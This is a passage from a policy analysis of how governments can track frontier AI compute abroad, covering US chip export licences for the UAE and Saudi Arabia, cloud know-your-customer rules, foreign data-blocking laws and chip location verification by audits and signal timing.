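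A buyer also has a reason to comply if it wants more chips later. At two kilowatts each, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use only about 70 megawatts of a five-gigawatt campus. On the day it received its approval, Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO, so it needed many more licences. A company that smuggled or misreported its first chips would risk losing access to the rest. This is an advantage over the situation in Singapore, where the government did not know where some imported servers had ended up.

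The approvals were for buyers, however, and the user may be a different company. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) describes a deal between Humain and Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company that rents computing power to others, for a planned site in north-western Saudi Arabia. If Nebius rents out computing power at Neom, Humain's customer list might name only Nebius, and the US government would have to ask Nebius who was training models there. Of the 84 megawatts that Humain announced in October, 50 are for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes as unnamed. Researchers and other governments do not know who it is, even if the Commerce Department does.

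### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026, less than eight months after approving G42's first large order, the US government stopped requiring licences for G42's chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows Emirati government agencies to import AI chips without a licence. It also exempts G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need licences, as does Humain in Saudi Arabia.

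The rule sets no reporting or customer-screening terms for the licence-free chips. It requires every "end user" to be on the approved list, but American export law defines an end user as someone who receives the item and ultimately uses it, so a company that only rents time on a chip in Abu Dhabi probably doesn't count as one. The 2025 conditions may also have lapsed, because the export regulations generally release buyers from licence conditions once they could get the same goods without a licence. A private agreement with the US government could still bind G42.

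*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) called the change a significant relaxation and found it unclear what the United States had gained. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) points to military cooperation and the UAE's renewed promise to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Those may be good reasons to supply the chips, but they don't help anyone find out how companies use them.

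*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that some critics feared G42 would rent the chips to China. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would improve AI security, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips has since reduced the risk of rentals to China, but it gives the US government much less information about customers from other countries.

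American officials still have some sources of information in the UAE. Exporters must keep records of their shipments, and the Bureau has an export control officer in the country. G42 and other Emirati companies must also avoid prohibited users and uses, with or without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that some Emirati companies had already built compliance systems to meet the security and anti-diversion terms of earlier approvals. They may keep these systems to stay on the approved list, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

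The US government will regain some leverage on 6 April 2027, when G42 and Core42 will lose their licence-free status unless they have "become US companies" or the Bureau has approved them again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define "become US companies". G42 has considered selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

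The definition matters a great deal for tracking. A minority American shareholding might change little, but if G42 moved its legal home to the United States, the US government would gain authority over the operator as well as the chips. It could then demand customer records that G42 controlled in Abu Dhabi, even if G42 no longer needed chip licences. Emirati law might still forbid G42 from handing over some of those records.

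### Export policy without data localization

The 2025 licences are good evidence that an exporting government can make foreign compute more visible by attaching conditions to chip exports, but weak evidence that data localization helps. The US government could have set the same terms for a country with no data law, and it relaxed them for the UAE because of defence and investment ties, not because Emirati data rules had changed.

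Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how well the conditions worked. Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish the conditions, mainly so that companies could plan their investments. Publication would also show other governments whether they included customer screening, and let those governments ask for the same information. For now, other governments have to trust that the US government is collecting it and will share it.

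The US government can influence a buyer's future behaviour only if the buyer still wants American chips. Gulf companies have few good alternatives as long as the leading Chinese chips are slower and China needs most of them at home. If that changed, the US government could still enforce its rules on chips already supplied, but it could no longer offer further shipments in return for information about earlier ones.

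## Know-your-customer rules when the cloud or its records are under foreign law

A KYC rule works only if a government can make the operator answer and the law lets the operator share what it knows. For data centres abroad, the US government can often meet the first condition more easily than the second, because American companies run many of them and American export law applies to the chips in most of the others. But European or Chinese law may restrict what the operator can tell a foreign government about its customers.

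### American operators in other countries

Richardson and colleagues searched for data centre projects in 193 countries until the third quarter of 2024. They found 775 working and planned projects in 123 countries, with a combined investment of $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | **48%** | **56%** |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
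| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

*The Chinese row includes Chinese companies' projects in China. Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The United States is almost the only country that could learn much about foreign compute through its own companies. Chinese companies' projects outside China made up about 1% of the investment, and companies from all other countries ran many small projects abroad but hardly any large ones.

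To estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, the researchers began with a figure of 54% for the share located in the United States. They then added the American-run share of the other 46%:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

This treats every unknown operator as non-American. If the unknown operators resemble the known ones, American companies run 48 of every 64 dollars of investment abroad, or 75%, and the total rises to about 89%:

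0.54 + 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.885

The same adjustment raises the estimate for AI projects from 80% to 88%, almost the same figure. American companies may therefore appear to have a larger share of AI investment only because the operators of AI projects are named more often.

The 89% is probably too high. Richardson and colleagues worked from a list of well-known cloud companies, so a project whose operator they could not identify is less likely to belong to Amazon or Microsoft. The 54% is also doubtful because it comes from a Synergy Research Group count of "hyperscale" data centres, the very large sites that the biggest cloud and internet companies use, and may not hold for all the world's compute.

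Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate puts 72% of recently added AI compute in the United States and about 10% in China. If American companies run between 56% and 75% of the remaining 18%, the US government can claim jurisdiction over 82% to 86% of that compute. This is close to the original range, though the inputs are quite different.

Investment is a rough substitute for compute because large buyers get discounts, construction wages differ between countries, and much of the money in the dataset was for data centres that nobody had built yet. Adani and Reliance have since announced plans worth $210 billion in India, more than half the value of the dataset. Counting both as locally operated would cut the American share of investment abroad from 48% to 30%, even if neither company had installed any chips yet. American companies have also announced large projects since 2024, so 30% is not a better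 estimate, but the 48% could change quickly.

The researchers' search method may also have affected the result. They asked a search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably turned up more government-backed projects than ordinary commercial ones. They also counted Equinix as an operator. Equinix mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers, so it may not know who uses the chips in its buildings.

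Operators also vary widely between countries, which a global percentage doesn't show. American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, the researchers found projects worth over $10 billion with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. India also has strict data rules for banks and brokers, so the pessimists' worry about local operators is more realistic there than in most of Europe.

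### What an American order can obtain

A US court can fine an American cloud company that ignores an order to hand over a customer record, but the US government may still not get the record. The employee who can open it may work in Frankfurt, where handing it over could break the law. The company may also have designed its systems so that its American staff can't open it.

The CLOUD Act settled one part of this problem by letting US warrants cover data that providers store abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators a customer's emails from a server in Dublin, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the Act.

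The Act extended the reach of existing orders, which American investigators use to ask about particular accounts, but it did not create a KYC scheme. Investigators need only a subpoena to get a customer's name, address, source of payment, and length and type of service. For more detailed records, they generally need a court order, and must show that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. An official who wanted a list of everyone who rented more than 3,000 chips last quarter would need a different law.

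In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked.

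The Commerce Department does not appear to have finished the rule. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such a bill would be less necessary if the companies were already required to report.

The 2024 proposal would have applied more easily to some foreign data centres than others. It covered American companies and their foreign branches, but it would probably have covered a locally incorporated subsidiary only as a reseller. A localization law that requires a local company to provide the service could therefore have changed who had to check customers' identities, even if the parent company remained American.

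### Remote access and export law

For years, American export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such rentals directly. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate when the Bureau issued its own rule in November.

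The November rule uses the Bureau's existing power over chips to require licences for large rentals to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries such as China. The requirement also applies after delivery. If the owner of a data centre in Jakarta starts renting it to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence, even if the owner bought the chips second-hand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that mixing the chips with foreign-made equipment doesn't remove the requirement.

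The rule applies to local operators as well as American ones, so an Indonesian company with no American parent or office still has to identify its customers if it uses American chips. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers may lose access to future chips if they have no licence by 17 February 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about these earlier rentals contestable, so the Remote Access Security Act could still give the government a firmer legal basis.

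In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the older licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The bureau's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to check whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. An operator may have to trace the customer through several holding companies to an individual shareholder, whose name is personal data.

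The licence threshold, equivalent to about 760 H100s, applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators without any operator reaching the threshold. Together, the 3,500 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under 90 days, at the 40% utilization assumed throughout. If the developer connected the sites to train one model, the sites might count as linked, but the operators might not know about the connection.

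The rule also requires operators to screen for certain customers, not to register all of them. An operator has to check every customer's ownership to find the Chinese companies, but it needs a licence only for the large ones. A French developer could therefore train a frontier model in Jakarta without appearing in any licence application about remote access. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, so an operator may have to find out what a Chinese customer is running, which is harder than finding out who the customer is.

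Unlike Egan and Heim's proposal, the November rule also covers large-scale serving, the work that localization laws affect most.

The rule separately requires a licence to export chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and the operator's nationality affects what the Bureau learns. The Bureau can attach conditions when it approves a shipment to a Malaysian cloud company. For an exempt shipment to an American company, it gets only the monthly reports that Stan describes. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports or transfers the chips files these reports, so they may show where the chips went but not who later rents them. The Bureau could therefore know more about a Malaysian operator's intended customers than about an American operator's, although it could use the CLOUD Act to investigate the American company.

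### Customer lists for chips sold to China

An earlier rule requires more detailed information about a smaller group of chips. In January 2026 the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200, and chips with similar or lower performance, to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

Several conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must submit:

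- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out prohibited users, such as military ones;
- a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or with a parent company there;
- a description of the physical security at the data centre.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't give the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless the Bureau agrees. That is stricter than most KYC proposals, which cover who rents the chips but not who later receives the model.

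The list identifies intended users but doesn't record how many chip-hours they eventually use. Its accuracy also depends on the buyer telling the exporter the truth, although the Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of the application. The conditions don't apply to chips sold to most of the world. A cloud company in Germany does not have to submit such a list to buy H200s, and the conditions for Gulf buyers came from separate agreements.

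### Laws against handing records abroad

Under the CLOUD Act, an American order applies to a record largely regardless of where it is stored, but blocking provisions in Europe and China make disclosure depend on an agreement, legal safeguards or official approval.

| Law | What it covers | When an operator may comply with a foreign demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data | Under an international agreement, or if another part of the GDPR permits the transfer |
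| EU: Data Act, Article 32 | Non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU | Under an international agreement; if there is none and disclosure could conflict with European law, only if the foreign legal system offers certain safeguards |
| China: Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | With the approval of the Chinese authorities |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Personal data stored in China | With the approval of the Chinese authorities |

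*The two Chinese provisions apply to requests from foreign courts and law enforcement agencies.*

The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and is the more important European law for chip-hours. Under its safeguards, a foreign order must give reasons and be specific, for example by linking the request to particular suspects. The operator must also be able to challenge the order in a foreign court, which must be able to take account of interests that European law protects. If the order meets these conditions, the operator may hand over only the minimum needed and normally has to tell the customer first.

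An American court order about one suspected smuggler could well pass this test, but a standing duty to report every large customer each month probably would not, because it wouldn't be specific. The Data Act therefore causes more trouble for the routine reports in most KYC proposals than for criminal investigations, which the CLOUD Act was written for.

Three of these four provisions apply because of where the data is, so data localization can affect access to records. A localization law that brings a customer file into the EU or China can also bring it under a blocking provision that would not have applied in Virginia.

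The operator's file about a customer is separate from the customer's own data and is often kept in a different place. A German bank may require an American cloud company to process its payment records in Frankfurt, while the company sends the invoice from a billing system in the United States. The GDPR would still protect any personal data in the billing file.

### One request in Frankfurt and Shanghai

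Suppose a customer rents 3,200 H100s in Frankfurt for 90 days. That is 6.9 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. An American official investigating a possible export offence wants to know who the customer is and how many chip-hours it used.

If an American cloud company runs the site, the official can start with the parent company in the United States. A subpoena should produce the customer's name and the type of service it bought, and a court order should produce the detailed usage records.

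European law may matter less here than the politics suggest. The GDPR protects the names of a company's directors but not the company's name or its chip-hours, and the official can look up a German company's directors in the public register. The customer might argue that the chip-hours are a trade secret, since they reveal how large a model it could have trained. If the only copy of the usage records is in Germany, the cloud company would then have to apply the Data Act's test. An order issued in a criminal investigation and limited to one cluster over three months has a good chance of passing.

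If a German company with no American business runs the site, an American subpoena has little practical force against it. The official can ask Germany for help under a legal assistance treaty, but such a request also requires a criminal investigation and may take longer than the training run. Otherwise, the official has to rely on the chips.

If the customer has a Chinese parent, the German operator should already know, because 3,200 H100s are more than four times the November threshold. The operator should also have applied for a licence, so the official may find the customer's name in the Bureau's own files. But if the customer is French, the operator had no reason to apply. The US government could threaten to withhold future chips unless the operator answered, but the operator would still have to follow European law, and the German government might object to the threat.

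Who runs the site therefore matters more to this request than where it is. The American company can be made to answer a question about any customer, while the German one has probably told the US government only about customers that American export law singles out.

In Shanghai, the official would have trouble finding an American-run site, because Chinese partners operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions in China. Those partners would need the Chinese government's approval to hand over either fact, because Chinese law makes no exception for company names or for harmless figures such as chip-hours. Under the Data Security Law, a partner that handed them over without approval could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in a serious case and could lose its business licence.

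The January conditions offer a way around this for H200s. The Chinese buyer gives its customer list to the exporter before the sale, and the exporter gives it to the Bureau. Technically, the buyer has given data to a supplier, not to a foreign law enforcement agency. Chinese officials could still object, since everyone involved knows the Bureau will receive the list. If they allowed the disclosure in order to get the chips, they would be accepting something they might well refuse if an American court demanded it.

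### Treaties

Governments have resolved similar conflicts before, and the most relevant case involved bank transfers. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks and kept copies of them in the United States. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then reorganized its network so that messages within Europe stayed in Europe, which put them out of reach of the subpoenas. An agreement between the EU and the United States restored access in 2010, on condition that Europol, the EU's police agency, check each American request.

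This case is good evidence for the pessimists' view that moving records can cut off an investigation, but it also shows that a treaty can reopen it. The Treasury had a strong argument because it was looking for terrorists and European governments wanted its findings. A government that wanted to know who was training large models would find it harder to show an immediate benefit.

The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other's companies. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. Talks with the EU on an electronic evidence agreement began in 2019. The existing agreements concern serious crime and require orders to name specific targets, so they would not authorize a monthly report on large cloud customers. A KYC scheme would need a new agreement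 or an addition to an existing one.

### Reports through the local regulator

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies report to an allied government, which would then share some of the information. This has a precedent in tax law. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, a 2010 American law, requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. Many banks could not do so without breaking local privacy or secrecy laws. More than a hundred countries and territories have signed agreements with the United States on this reporting. Under the most common type, a bank reports to its own country's tax authority, which passes the information on.

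They had a strong reason to sign, because the American law imposes a 30% tax on certain American payments to banks that don't comply. The supply of chips could give the US government similar leverage over operators. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion already risk import restrictions and new licence requirements.

The comparison is less encouraging in two respects. First, tax authorities already knew how to collect information from banks, but few governments have an office that collects information about compute. Second, existing records are incomplete. Even India's customer records omit chip-hours, and the EU's energy database does not identify customers.

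The other difficulty is trust. A tax authority gains little by hiding an American's bank account, but a government may have good reason to hide a training run by its own leading developer or its armed forces. Local reporting would therefore be least reliable for the projects other governments most wanted to know about, and would work best for foreign customers and commercial developers in allied countries.

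### Totals without names

An operator or regulator could also share only totals, such as the chip-hours each large customer used, and leave out names and other personal data. This avoids most of the problem with the GDPR. It may also make trade secrets easier to protect, provided nobody can guess the customer from the size of the total.

A government can't detect a training run split between operators if their reports give only usage totals without customer names. Suppose a developer rents 1,600 H100s from each of two operators for 90 days. Each operator reports that an unnamed customer used 3.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A government reading both reports can't tell whether one developer had enough compute to reach the EU's threshold or two developers each fell well below it.

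Regulators could solve this by replacing each customer's name with a code that is always the same for that customer. If they made the codes by putting company registration numbers through a public formula, anyone could run every number in the register through it and match the codes to companies. Adding a secret key to the formula would prevent this, but the German and French regulators would have to use the same key, or the same developer would have a different code in each country.

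They would also need to give the same code to companies with a common parent, since a developer could otherwise rent from each operator through a different subsidiary. Operators using American chips already have to make the necessary ownership checks under the November rule. The regulators could then add up the chip-hours for each code and reveal a customer's name to other governments only if the combined total passed an agreed threshold. Most customers would never reach it, so their names would stay with the regulator at home.

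## Verifying where chips are across borders

Customer records cover only the chips that operators admit to having, so they miss smuggled chips and any training runs that use them. A government that wants to follow frontier compute must also check that exported chips are where they should be. This requires much less information from abroad than a KYC rule does, but the host country still has to admit inspectors or allow signals from the chips to leave the country.

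### The scale of diversion

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025. Some more dramatic figures are weaker evidence of smuggling. A letter from senators, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a 3,400% surge in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but Malaysia was also building large data centres, so legitimate buyers may account for much of the increase. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports on documents showing $13.3 billion in contracts involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating. At the price Indosat paid for its racks in Jakarta, that sum would buy about 300,000 Blackwell chips. But the contracts don't show where any chips ended up, and Megaspeed denies diverting them to China.

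In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. He acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that it was happening, which the commentator Nick Patience says was the first time he had done so. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports smuggling to Russia as well.

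Location checks can address only part of China's access to American chips, because the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may be where their licences say they should be.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with the Republican Bill Huizenga, according to Fortune (2025). Foster had planned a stricter bill, telling Reuters that he wanted rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), omits the rules on stopping chips and states that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or to make companies build location hardware into a chip.

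Under the draft, the department would have a year to require location verification for advanced AI chips before anyone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. This would cover resales abroad, but a chip already installed in a foreign data centre would apparently need no check until someone sold or moved it. The rule could therefore take years to reach most chips abroad.

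The draft lists three ways to verify location:

- **Audits.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- **Certification.** A company with its headquarters in the United States, or one of its subsidiaries, confirms that it can account for all the chips. It must have continuous and secure control of them.
- **Timed signals.** A trusted "landmark" server contacts the chip and estimates its distance from the delay.

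Under the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the department could also approve other methods. One method would be enough, and the department would choose which, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

Two further provisions could help a government follow frontier compute. Anyone with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user. This register of American AI chips abroad would probably list the companies that operate the chips but not those that rent them. The July edits appear to drop an instruction to study "workload verification", meaning ways to check what a chip is computing.

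The Act is not yet law. Congressional leaders want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, together with two other bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. China's government denounced this plan in July 2026 (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the leaders needed, and they expected to release the text within days.

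Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing. The final wording could differ from the drafts. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests a company could comply without timed signals. If the president signs the bill in December and it keeps the one-year deadline, the department would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

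### Audits and certificates

An auditor doesn't need to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips at a large site is missing and the auditor asks to see *n* of them, chosen at random from the export records, the chance of discovering the loss is

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the same chance takes about 300 checks. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the site, so the cost of auditing depends much more on the number of sites than on how many chips they hold.

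The auditor also has to confirm that each chip is real, since smugglers may leave replicas behind, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. A chip that can sign a message with its own secret key is much harder to replace with a replica, so a good audit would electronically check each chip in the sample.

Rehman objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips or bring the missing ones back for the day. Inspections at random times or very short notice would largely solve this, but the host country would have to agree to them in advance, because an American inspector who needs a visa and a police escort for each visit can't arrive unannounced.

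Certification removes the need for a visit. Microsoft could count its own chips in Abu Dhabi and report the result from its headquarters. Large cloud companies already have reasons to track their chips. Alphabet does so across its data centres to protect its AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The department would have to trust the company's count, but a company that falsified it would risk losing access to chips everywhere.

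This method may be available for about half the compute outside the United States, since Richardson and colleagues found that data centres operated by American companies accounted for 48% of data centre investment there. It isn't available for Humain's compute in Saudi Arabia or Jio's in India. A French sovereign cloud built on Google's software probably wouldn't qualify either, because a French company controls the machines.

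### Timing a chip's reply

To time a chip, the server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signal has to travel both ways, at about 200 km per millisecond in fibre, which gives

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (round trip − time the chip takes to sign) / 2

The server can't verify how long the chip took to sign, so the safe assumption is that signing took no time. Each millisecond of the round trip then corresponds to at most 100 km between the chip and the server, so a reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

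A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. However, radio links and some new hollow fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, faster than ordinary fibre, so a careful inspector would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100.

The table shows how fast a reply from the wrong place could be. A chip that replies sooner than this can't be there.

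| Trusted server | Place to rule out | Distance | Fastest reply by fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, in southern China | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Dubai | Iran's mainland coast | 150 km | 1.5 ms |
| Manama, in Bahrain | Khobar, in eastern Saudi Arabia | 40 km | 0.4 ms |
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, in Malaysia | 20 km | 0.2 ms |

*Distances are approximate straight lines. Cables are longer, so real replies take more time.*

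Suppose a chip licensed for Malaysia responds to the Singapore server in 3 milliseconds. It must be within 300 km, or 450 km with the more careful allowance, so it can't be in China. The check would work even if a poor connection tripled the delay. Timing is therefore a very good way to check whether a chip has gone to China, which is what the US government asks about most often.

Timed signals are a poor way to verify a chip's location near a border. To prove that a chip is in Bahrain and not in eastern Saudi Arabia, a server in Manama would need a reply in less than 0.4 milliseconds, and the network equipment and the chip's signing of the reply could easily take longer than that. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds;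 Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Khobar, in Saudi Arabia, is just over that distance from Manama, and Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is closer than that to Singapore. Timed signals might not have revealed the movement of servers from Singapore to Malaysia in 2025, though they could have shown that the chips were still in the region.

The position of the trusted server matters as much as the precision of its clock. If the nearest one to Bahrain were in Frankfurt, 4,400 km away, a reply from a chip in Bahrain would take at least 44 milliseconds, and probably much longer, since cables don't run straight. A reply after 60 milliseconds would show only that the chip was within 6,000 km of Frankfurt. That area includes Iran and the Chinese city of Ürümqi, so the check couldn't rule out either of the places that American officials would worry about.

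Using several servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. But if the circles are large, the area where they overlap may still include part of another country. Proving that a chip is in a small country generally requires at least one server in that country or just across the border, with a fast connection to the chip.

The method also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. Someone who copied the key could put the copy in a machine beside the trusted server, send the chip to China and still pass every check. Voltgrid News reports a similar warning about opponents with the means to fake a chip's location. The weakness is serious against a government with a good chip laboratory but small against most resellers, who would need to extract a different key from every chip they smuggled.

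### Nvidia's software and the feasibility dispute

Nvidia began with software that customers could choose to install. Reports in late 2025 said it could indicate which country a chip was in without using GPS (The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the software monitored the health, integrity and inventory of a customer's chips, but did not formally confirm that it could locate them.

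The software is now called Fleet Intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it estimates location from server data and communication delays, and operators can use it to prove their chips' identity and location to American auditors. It is free and covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is roughly 1% of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips they are.

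On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). Most of these "neoclouds" can't use the Act's certification option. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

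Voltgrid News found no start date in the announcement, no list of chips and no penalty for operators that refuse. It also reports that the signed checks work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two newest generations. Verifying the location of older H100s, which can still train large models, would require audits or some other method.

Fleet Intelligence is useful even though a smuggler won't install it on a stolen chip, because an auditor notices when a legitimate operator's chip stops reporting. The operator then has to explain whether the chip is broken, switched off or gone. This works only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting and follows up on the missing ones.

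Whether companies could track chips at all was in dispute until recently. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But that November Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives, though they had never put anything in writing, had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

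Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account much more credible, since a company would be unlikely to require customers to use a tool it thought could not work. The trade group's point about testing is still reasonable, because showing auditors which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is far easier than catching a customer that wants to deceive them.

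Buyers may accept the software if it helps them get chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a regional base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use it if that helped win approval for shipments. But he complained that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. The July 2025 draft would have the department recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips have good security mechanisms, which would give host governments a similar reason to cooperate.

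### China's objection

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, the chip it had designed for China. According to Fortune, the regulators said they were protecting the "cybersecurity and data security of Chinese users" and mentioned American lawmakers' calls to build tracking into exported chips.

Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company argued that hackers could exploit such features and that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor. That argument is strong against a hidden way to disable a chip, but weaker against a location check that the operator installs knowingly and that can't change how the chip works. Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as this kind of check.

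Chinese officials may not find that distinction very reassuring. With a register of chips in China, the US government would know where the country's best computers are, even if nobody could switch them off. China's regulators also objected in the language of data protection, which makes this the clearest case so far of a government treating a chip's location as something its data laws should protect.

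China's objection to chips sending location signals abroad does little harm to the search for smuggled chips. If a chip licensed for Malaysia stops replying, American officials have reason to investigate, regardless of whether China would have allowed the signal out. The objection matters more for chips that Nvidia sells legally in China, because the US government would have trouble checking whether they had moved from a licensed commercial data centre to a military one. Similar objections from Europe, India or the Gulf would be more damaging, since many more American chips are there.

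### What localization changes

Localization makes audits more expensive if it spreads chips over more sites. At a single site with 100,000 chips, an auditor needs one visit and about 59 checks to have a good chance of noticing that 5% are missing. If the same chips are split evenly among fifty sites, the same assurance about each site takes fifty visits and nearly 3,000 checks. The auditor could then notice much smaller losses, about 100 chips at one site instead of 5,000, but the travel and negotiations would cost far more.

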